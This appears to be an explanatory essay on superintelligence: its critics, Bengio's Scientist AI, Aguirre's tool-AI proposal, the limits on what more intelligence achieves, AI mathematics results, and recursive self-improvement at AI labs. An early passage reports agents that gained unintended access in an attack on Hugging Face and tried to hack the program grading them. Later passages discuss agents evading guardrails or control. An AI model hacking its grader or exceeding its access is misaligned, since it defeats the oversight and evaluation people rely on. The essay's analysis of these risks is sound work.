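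Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take AI seriously but expect it to spread slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organizations take time to change and a model that passes a test may still be unreliable at work. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor gave the example of radiologists, who are still in demand.

The recommendation has held up better in 2026 than the description. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July gained access nobody had meant to give them. An opinion article on the technology site ITWeb argues that such incidents reveal excessive permissions, exposed passwords and poor supervision, and that saying an AI has "gone rogue" hides the responsibility of the people who set it up. The article is right about responsibility, and tighter permissions might well have prevented the attack. But permissions don't explain why the agents tried to hack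 the program that was grading them, which is not something that technologies such as power stations do.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, objects that it is odd to call a technology normal if it could leave people formally in charge but with little real control. It points to a future Narayanan himself has described, in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI.

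Other critics focus on who benefits from talk of superintelligence. Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) calls Meta's use of the word "really just marketing". Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, compare the way some writers imagine AGI to the alchemists' search for a substance that would purify everything it touched. The ITWeb article adds that if AI seems unstoppable, questions about cost and accountability sound like resistance to progress, and that companies can cite even the dangers when asking for more money. TVW reports that LeCun considers centralized control of AI the biggest danger because AI will come to filter all the information people receive.

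The companies gain from using the word "superintelligence", but that doesn't make their warnings false. Anthropic's pause on general releases, for example, is expensive if the aim is publicity. Present and future harms don't always compete for attention, because independent testing, incident reports and limits on what agents can access would help with both. Critics have a stronger case that superintelligence diverts legislators' limited time than that it diverts money, because an investor who hopes to own part of a superintelligence might not otherwise put the same sum into hospital software.

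The critics' best point is that companies should have to show benefits that outweigh the drawbacks. No mathematical proof would meet that demand, and a company could meet it with systems much less capable than a superintelligence.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building intelligent AI without agency. This "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions, but it would have no goals to pursue in it. It would therefore have no reason to seek resources or resist correction, however intelligent it became.

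The system has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. In symbols, with T standing for a theory,

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(T | data) · P(answer | question, T)

The sum includes all the theories, so the answer reflects the system's uncertainty about which is true. Suppose one theory has a 60% probability of being true and implies that a new drug has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, while another has a 40% probability and implies a 50% chance. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would report a risk of 0.1%, whereas averaging over both, weighted by probability, gives about 20%.

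A Scientist AI would also be trained differently from an LLM. An LLM is trained to imitate what people write and then to produce answers they approve of, so it can learn to deceive as people do. A Scientist AI would instead be trained to explain why people write what they do. If an employee writes that she loves her job, possible explanations include that she means it and that she expects her manager to read it.

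A forecast can influence events, as when an election prediction affects the vote. To keep the system from steering events this way, Bengio and colleagues propose that it answer as if it did not exist or could not affect anything. They also expect it to get safer with more computing power, which should bring it closer to the single best solution to its training problem. This claim applies to an ideal version of the system. A real neural network would only approximate that version, and could be confidently wrong about questions unlike any in its training.

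Scientists could use the system to propose hypotheses and choose the experiments that best distinguish between them, which people would then run. Bengio and colleagues also hope the system could one day help researchers build superintelligence more safely, so they reject the current route to it more firmly than the goal itself.

### Aguirre's tools

In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023; last revised March 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers can build systems with any one of them, and often two, without creating something that could replace people.

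| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | Moderate |
| Chatbot that only answers questions | Low | High | High |
| Agent that can run a company | High | High | High |

A narrow system may lack the skills to escape control, and a person decides what a system without autonomy does next. Aguirre wants governments to forbid systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence until developers can guarantee that those systems are secure, and to encourage all other AI as "Tool AI". People could still decide to go further later, after a global discussion, if they had strong safety guarantees.

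Aguirre described the leading systems of the time as intelligent and general but limited in autonomy. Autonomy is much less limited now that agents work for hours on their own, so a law based on his scheme would have to restrict products that companies already sell.

### Whether tools would stay tools

The obvious objection is that somebody will turn the tool into an agent. With a few dozen lines of code, a programmer can ask a question-answering system which action would make the most money, carry out the answer automatically, report the result and ask again. At least a person would have chosen this goal and written it down, unlike a hidden goal that the model acquired in training. But the best way to make money might still include stopping anyone from interfering.

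Tools may also lose to agents in competition. Suppose that AI can do 95% of a project 100 times faster, but the remaining 5% is human review, which takes as long as before. The whole project then goes about 17 times faster, while a rival that automates the review too goes 100 times faster. A 17-fold speedup would be wonderful for a patient waiting for a cure, but it would leave a company far behind that rival.

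Bengio and colleagues allow that some companies may keep building agents, and suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action causes harm and block the action if that chance is too high. This lets companies keep much of the speed. But small risks add up. If the guardrail allows any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, and an agent takes 10,000 independent actions just below that limit, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. The guardrail would therefore have to track the total risk as well as the risk of each action. It would also have to withstand an agent that searches for harmful actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

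Aguirre relies on law instead, so that tools don't have to beat agents in the market. He points out that countries already refuse to do some things they could do, such as bioengineering humans, and thinks his limits would need less international cooperation than people expect. But an inspector can find a data centre much more easily than a few dozen lines of code that turn a chatbot into an agent, so a ban on autonomy alone would be very hard to enforce. That is a good reason for Aguirre's stricter proposal, which is to hold AI's general capability at about human level.

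## Would more intelligence bring the promised benefits?

If Wang is right that AI models now lack know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation more than intelligence, building more intelligent AI might not help much. The humanitarian case for superintelligence assumes that a shortage of intelligence holds back cures and growth. On Wang's account, that shortage is ending, but the diseases are still uncured.

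Wang expects AI to fill the other gaps too, based on its progress since December 2024. That month, OpenAI's o3 model began to solve the hardest problems in the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Raj reports that Wang thinks those problems demand more intellect than most engineers and business people need in their daily work. The models still couldn't do those people's jobs because they lacked context and practical skill. Over the next two years, developers supplied enough of both to make models good at coding and cybersecurity. According to the Free Press Journal, Wang now considers coding nearly solved and expects AI to speed up research in biology, weapons and economics as well.

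One reply is that know-how, infrastructure and experimentation are most of the work. Even by Wang's account, it took two years to turn skill at competition problems into skill at programming, where running the code shows within seconds whether it works. The same step could take longer in biology, where a researcher may wait months to learn whether a treatment worked in a mouse.

### What a very intelligent system could run short of

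In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei offers a useful way to think about this disagreement by asking how much being smarter helps with a task and what else the task needs. Similarly, an air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help once it has run out of planes.

One limit on what more intelligence could achieve is the time that physical processes take. Cells need time to grow and animals need time to age, and scientists often have to finish one experiment before they can design the next. Another limit is data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligence might be no better able to choose until somebody built a bigger accelerator.

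Some systems are also too complex to predict. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every τ days, the current measurements are off by e, and a forecast is useless once its error reaches E, the forecast lasts for

T = τ · log₂(E/e)

If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days. A more intelligent forecaster would still be limited by the precision of the measurements.

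Finally, human institutions can limit the benefits of more intelligence. Laws govern clinical trials, people are slow to change their habits, and governments make their own decisions. An aligned AI would not break the law to get around these obstacles. Amodei cites nuclear power and supersonic flight as working technologies that regulation or misplaced fear held back.

Most of these limits can loosen with time. An AI system might find a way to use cells in a dish for experiments that now require live animals, or it might help design the accelerator. So Amodei expects bottlenecks to limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but less so as AI systems gradually find ways round them. He and more sceptical people disagree mainly about how long that will take.

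### Mathematics

None of these limits matters much in mathematics. Mathematicians don't need laboratories, and a computer can check a proof written in Lean. More intelligence should therefore help in mathematics if it helps anywhere, and it did help there in 2026.

In May, an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. In September, OpenAI announced a much bigger result, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit. OpenAI's agents found that it can. Their example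 is a vortex that spins ever faster while its total energy stays finite, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

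The 88 hours are only part of the history. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on related problems for almost a year, using both Claude and OpenAI's tools. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on his sessions, and says he got no answer. On 20 November, he and Alpöge announced a stronger solution.

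OpenAI also released hundreds of other results in October. Understanding AI counts 706, while Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* counts 377. One of the results was a 49-page proof of a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis. A few weeks later, the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said he had condensed its argument to half a page.

Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis took about six weeks. He chose the overall approach, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis.

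Nobody can read all 17 million lines of the proof, but a small program at the core of Lean, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The two main remaining risks are that the kernel has a bug and that the theorem isn't really the Riemann Hypothesis. To rule out a bug, volunteers ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages. They also used two independent tools to compare the theorem with a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. The proof passed all these checks, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026).

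People have begun to understand the proof faster than its length suggested. On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues, again with Claude, published a 76,000-line version. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then explained the basic argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page account for human readers (MeteoWeb, *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani*, 2026).

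The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize. The institute requires a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

These results are strong evidence that mathematics was short of intelligence, but weaker evidence that more intelligence will benefit humanity. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann Hypothesis was true, and hundreds of papers and books had explored what would follow, so certainty changes little outside mathematics. Engineers won't design aircraft differently because a carefully arranged vortex can blow up in theory. Any practical value will probably come from new methods, which people must understand before they can use them elsewhere. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" by the Riemann result but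 found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understood it (International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)).

The results should still make us wary of confident claims about what AI can't do. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records had put the chance of anyone solving another of the Clay Institute's problems by the end of the year at 10%. But as Understanding AI points out, a model that solves the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding.

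### Biology

Biology faces all the limits that mathematics doesn't. Amodei, who used to work on measuring proteins, says the problem with biological data is more its quality than its quantity. A measurement may show that a protein is present without showing which cells it came from or where in the cell it was.

He cites AlphaFold as proof that AI can overcome this kind of difficulty, since it predicted protein shapes far better than decades of physical modelling had. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined by experiment over about fifty years, and few other parts of biology have a dataset that large and clean.

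Amodei replies that sceptics picture AI as a tool for analysing data, while he pictures a "virtual biologist" that could collect the missing data itself by deciding which experiments to run, directing lab robots or people, and inventing new instruments. It could run many experiments at the same time, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow, and for the results of one experiment before starting another that depends on them. Amodei is therefore open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one.

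Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is probably the best-known drug that AI helped to design. It was developed to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI both to choose which protein to target and to design a molecule that blocks it, work that took about 18 months and ended in early 2021. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-week trial that tested the drug against a placebo on 71 patients in China. By the end, the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while the 17 on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

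That is promising, but groups this small can differ by chance, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. The results also came out more than four years after the design work ended, and the drug still needed larger trials. AI may have shortened the design work, which was already the shorter part of the project.

### A ten-year drug programme

Computer scientists have a formula for this situation, called Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

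1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose that a drug programme takes ten years, and that thinking accounts for 30% of that time. If thinking becomes instant, seven years remain, so the programme goes only 1.4 times as fast. If thinking becomes ten times faster, 7.3 years remain. An infinitely fast mind would therefore finish less than four months sooner than one that thinks ten times as fast as people.

This calculation treats the other seven years as fixed, which is unfair to Amodei's case. He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months, so researchers need a huge study to tell the benefit from chance. For a simple comparison of two groups, the number of patients needed in each is roughly

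n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the drug's average benefit divided by the normal spread between patients. (This gives an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual 5% significance level.) A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, but one that works four times as well needs only 25. Amodei thinks a really effective drug could get through development in about a year.

More intelligence could also reduce failures. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail to win approval, often because they turn out not to work in people. The table shows what 100 teams could achieve if each worked on one programme at a time. Each row includes the improvements from the rows above it, and the numbers are illustrative.

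| What improves | Years per programme | Successful drugs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1.0 |
| Thinking becomes instant | 7 | 1.4 |
| Everything else takes half as long | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Three in ten drugs succeed instead of one | 3.5 | 8.6 |

The last row comes close to Amodei's tenfold acceleration, but the gain from avoiding failures would be somewhat smaller in practice because failures often end early. Most of the improvement comes from better drugs and trials, and only a little from faster thinking. His prediction therefore depends on whether AI can reliably predict what will work in a human body, which one small trial of rentosertib isn't enough to determine.

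Ageing is the hardest case, because a trial that waits to see whether people live longer takes decades. Amodei hopes for a reliable biomarker, a measurement that would quickly show whether a treatment is slowing ageing. Doctors have made mistakes with such shortcuts before. In the 1980s, they gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, and a trial later found that some of these drugs increased deaths. Researchers could test a biomarker of ageing on stored blood samples from people whose later lives are on record. But to be sure that a treatment that improves the biomarker also lengthens life, they would still have to wait to see whether treated people live longer.

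### The wider economy

A brilliant design for a bridge is worth little without steel. Suppose that an economy's output Y depends on intelligence I and physical capacity P (workers, machines and materials), and that neither can replace the other very well. A simple way to write this is

1/Y = a/I + (1 − a)/P

This is Amdahl's law again, with a as the share of thinking. If a is a half and intelligence increases a thousandfold while physical capacity stays the same, output doubles and then hardly grows any further. But if better thinking can replace physical resources more easily, as when a delivery company plans shorter routes and needs fewer trucks, a better formula may be

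Y = I^a · P^(1 − a)

With this formula, the same thousandfold increase multiplies output by about 32. Both formulas are plausible for small changes, and nobody has experience of large ones, so economists can disagree enormously about AI without either side making an obvious mistake.

Intelligence could also increase physical capacity. If robots could build more robots, as Altman envisions, neither limit would last long. The speed would depend on mines, power stations and building permits as well as robot design. AI research is a partial exception because most of its experiments run on computers.

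Amodei bases his hopes for poor countries partly on several East Asian economies that grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century, after their governments made a few good decisions, such as promoting exports. He suggests that AI advisers could help other countries do as well or better. But those successes have been public knowledge for decades, and many governments that could have learned from them did not. Some lacked good advice, while others had leaders who gained from the existing arrangements. A superintelligence would help the first group much more than the second, unless it made the decisions itself, which Amodei does not want.

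### Which benefits need superintelligence

Doctors have been able to cure most cases of tuberculosis since the 1950s. The World Health Organization's *Global Tuberculosis Report 2025* estimates that the disease still killed 1.23 million people in 2024. Countries spent $5.9 billion fighting it that year, against a target of $22 billion a year by 2027. Governments could prevent most of these deaths by funding existing treatment, without a superintelligence.

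Better technology can make delivery easier, though. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the disease survived until the 1970s. The campaign that ended it relied on both political effort and a freeze-dried vaccine that stayed effective in the heat. Amodei makes a similar point about malaria. People can catch it again after treatment, so a single-dose vaccine would be far simpler to deliver than repeated courses of drugs. Releasing mosquitoes that can't carry the disease might be simpler still.

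| Benefit | Main obstacle now | What more intelligence could add |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing Alzheimer's disease | Scientists don't understand the cause well enough | Better measurements and theories |
| Slowing ageing | Poor understanding and very long trials | New treatments and a reliable biomarker |
| Ending deaths from tuberculosis | Money and delivery | A better vaccine or a shorter treatment |
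| Growth in the poorest countries | Corruption and weak institutions | Better plans, if governments follow them |
| Preventing nuclear war | Distrust between governments | Better ways to verify agreements |

Roughly three quarters of deaths worldwide are from non-communicable diseases such as heart disease, cancer and dementia. Better medical care could already prevent many of the earlier deaths, but there is no cure for what kills most old people. Much of the promised medical benefit therefore depends on better science, and the first condition holds better for health than for poverty or peace.

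This affects how many deaths to attribute to a year's delay. In the simple calculation, superintelligence would prevent all 60 million deaths a year. Deaths that governments could prevent now with existing medicines are a poor reason to hurry, at least if somebody is willing to pay for the medicines. If nobody is, those deaths are a reason to hurry after all, because a cheap new vaccine might save people whom a funding appeal would not. Deaths from old age are a reason to hurry either way, unless narrower tools could also find the treatments. That may be possible, since AlphaFold and rentosertib both came from systems far below superintelligence.

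## What would have to be built, and how far along is it?

No company has published a design for superintelligence. The leading labs plan to keep extending methods that already work until AI systems can do AI research, and then have those systems find whatever is still missing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this as the core of the business plan Anthropic presented to investors. He calls it "closing the loop" and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

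### From larger training runs to automated research

The most familiar part of the plan is to train larger models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power behind leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Better algorithms also cut the computing needed each year to about a third of what it was the year before, so the combined effect is as if computing power grew 13- or 14-fold a year.

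A rough calculation shows how much electricity this takes. Suppose a training run needs 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. To finish in 100 days, a company would need about 116,000 chips. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, they would use about 160 megawatts, roughly as much as 130,000 American homes. Three more years of growth at 4.5 times a year would multiply the computing by about 90. Even if chips became four times as energy-efficient, a 100-day run would need nearly 4 gigawatts, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors.

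Companies may not find enough power, money or land to keep adding computing capacity at the current pace. Anthropic's computing commitments already total roughly $800 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

Text for training is also running short. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) predicts that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Its co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

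Labs therefore increasingly rely on a kind of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can grade the result, as in mathematics and programming. It takes a lot of computing power when tasks are long. An agent that works for ten hours may get only one grade at the end, so a million attempts take ten million hours of running the model. If 1% succeed, the model has 10,000 successes to learn from.

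Labs can also run many agents at once, as OpenAI did with about 10,000 on the Navier–Stokes problem. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's, a single leading developer would already have enough chips to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. But a million researchers wouldn't make a million times as much progress as one, because they would often duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

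They would also need chips for experiments, since an idea for a better training method is of little use until somebody trains a model with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10%. Automated researchers also run on chips, so they compete with those experiments for computing. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

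### When the loop speeds up

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves out the fact that research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by adapting a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing it needs to reach a given ability, and let R be research effort. Then

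dA/dt = k · R^λ · A^(1 − β)

Here λ is the return to effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the software improves.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Better software lets the same chips run more researchers, or better ones, so assume that R grows in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A then varies as

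A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, growth keeps speeding up. If λ is smaller, progress slows down, even though machines do all the work. The table assumes that the first doubling of A takes a year.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times | 3.5 years | 20 years |

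Growth accelerates much faster in the equation dx/dt = kx², used earlier to illustrate hyperbolic growth. There λ − β is 1, and each doubling takes half as long as the last.

Full automation of AI research would therefore not guarantee an intelligence explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly concludes that an explosion begins when the feedback from self-improvement outweighs the growing difficulty of research, not at any particular level of intelligence.

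Nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the truth. Chan and colleagues cite estimates for three areas of AI research in which the ratio of λ to β is between 1.2 and 1.9, though they acknowledge that the data are limited. They calculate that if the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else limited progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Cunningham and colleagues use a ratio of about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. A ratio of 1 is the boundary between progress speeding up and slowing down, so a small error in their estimate could change which of the two it predicts.

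A shortage of computing power for experiments could also stop the loop. Suppose that thinking and experiments matter equally, so that R is the square root of their product. If AI multiplies the thinking while the number of experiments stays fixed, λ is effectively halved. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the exponent falls from 0.2 to −0.15, and growth slows down instead of speeding up.

Better software could overcome this by reducing the compute that experiments need, provided that researchers can learn what works from small models. If experiments have to grow as much as the largest training runs do, the limited evidence that Chan and colleagues cite suggests that software improvements alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. Researchers already extrapolate from small experiments to large models, but not always reliably.

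In practice, the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, and more capable AI brings in revenue to buy more of them. Progress could therefore continue even if the software loop stopped, but its speed would depend on how quickly people could build factories and power stations. Training a frontier model can also take three months or more, about as long as the tenth doubling in the first row of the table, so later doublings would have to come mostly from improving existing models or from much shorter training runs.

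### How much research AI does now

METR defines a model's "time horizon" as how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It rose from about four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

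A model with a 12-hour horizon can still be unreliable at 12-hour tasks. If a project consists of ten such tasks in a row and the model has a 50% chance of completing each, it will finish about one project in a thousand, unless somebody catches and repairs the failures.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads, with people supervising only at a high level. Chan and colleagues report that it rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. That is a large increase, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Claude may also be leading the easier work, so its share of the progress could be smaller than its share of the work.

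OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

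It is harder to tell whether AI can do open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often such work would be rejected. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. The two results are compatible because choosing a good next step is easier than completing a whole project.

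Reports from staff are the weakest evidence. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees who used its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. The figures come from interviews and informal polls. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and warned that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

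Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but METR's Thomas Kwa argues that this doesn't necessarily make research eight times as fast. If code becomes easy to write, engineers can try many more ideas without coming up with good ones any more often.

### Whether Anthropic has doubled its pace

A better test is whether the models are improving faster. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when the company makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace, and automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change. In August, Anthropic said that progress had still sped up "by less than a factor of 2", according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). METR read the private version of Anthropic's report and calculated from its figures that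 the factor was 1.97. METR judged it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against this (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, scores on the index have grown about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If that is right, Anthropic would be improving its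 models at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

The estimate is uncertain, though. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure for all developers together is 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the change. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also cautions that the speed-up might apply only to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade.

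Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replies in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the missing details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a good reason to withhold them, but the public then has to rely on METR's judgement.

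On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold after all. Zinner points out that Anthropic based this conclusion on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this. The August finding is therefore out of date, but the new one is partly a forecast, and Anthropic has not published enough evidence for others to assess it. Other labs may be seeing something similar. Constantin reports that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a recent leap in its Gemini models.

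Even a confirmed doubling wouldn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because AI might be speeding up only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each use half the computing in a training run, and AI cuts the computing needed for one of them to almost nothing. The whole run becomes about twice as efficient, and then progress stalls until somebody improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt".

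They also estimate how strong the loop was by mid-2026. On their figures, doubling software quality raises a model's score on the Epoch index by four or five points. For the loop to sustain itself, those points must also double research effort, or add about 15% per point. They compare this with an earlier survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when they had no clear effect on productivity, so productivity rose by about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software quality raises research effort by only about half.

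The 9% figure is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate their gains and research needs more than staff time, but the benefit of each extra point seems to be rising. Taken at face value, the recent jump in self-reported productivity would pass the 15% threshold unless the new internal model scored at least five points higher than Mythos 5. These reports are too unreliable to establish that the loop sustains itself, but Cunningham and colleagues' estimate is no longer much reassurance against that possibility.

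The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026). He reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is about to take over the research. He wrote in September, before METR published its findings on Anthropic's unreleased models, but his objection is still a good one. A model can improve quickly on standard tests without getting much better at the work its developers need done.

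### Forecasts of arrival

Expert forecasts differ by decades, partly because they are about different things. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of 170 experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013, on when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about a more demanding standard. Others have tried to predict when AI will take over AI research.

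| Who and when | Date | Forecast event |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's experts, 2012–13 | 50% chance by 2040 | Machines can do most human professions |
| Benjamin Todd, 2026 | Plausibly by the end of 2027 | AI research at Anthropic is nearly fully automated |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Mid-2028, on some tentative extrapolations | AI can do AI research projects that take months |
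| Jack Clark, May 2026 | 60% chance by the end of 2028 | An AI system could build its own successor |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |

Most of these dates are not for superintelligence, but Müller and Bostrom did ask how soon it would follow human-level machines. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within 30 years. They warned that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years in the future, regardless of when they are made.

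Todd's forecast, which appears in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates the trend in Anthropic's automation data. This extrapolation may be too simple, because the last tasks to automate are likely to be the hardest. But people who expected a slower pace have also been wrong recently. Mowshowitz says METR's team did not expect such a large speed-up, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

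Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether skill at AI research will carry over to other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help improve AI software, from "broad" ones, which matter in the wider economy. The loop needs only narrow abilities, but superintelligence has to exceed people in virtually every field. A system that excelled at AI research might find a way to learn other subjects from very little data, and superintelligence could then follow within a few years. If each field needs its own slow experiments, Anthropic could be right about its pace and superintelligence could still be decades away.

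## Can it be made safe before it arrives?

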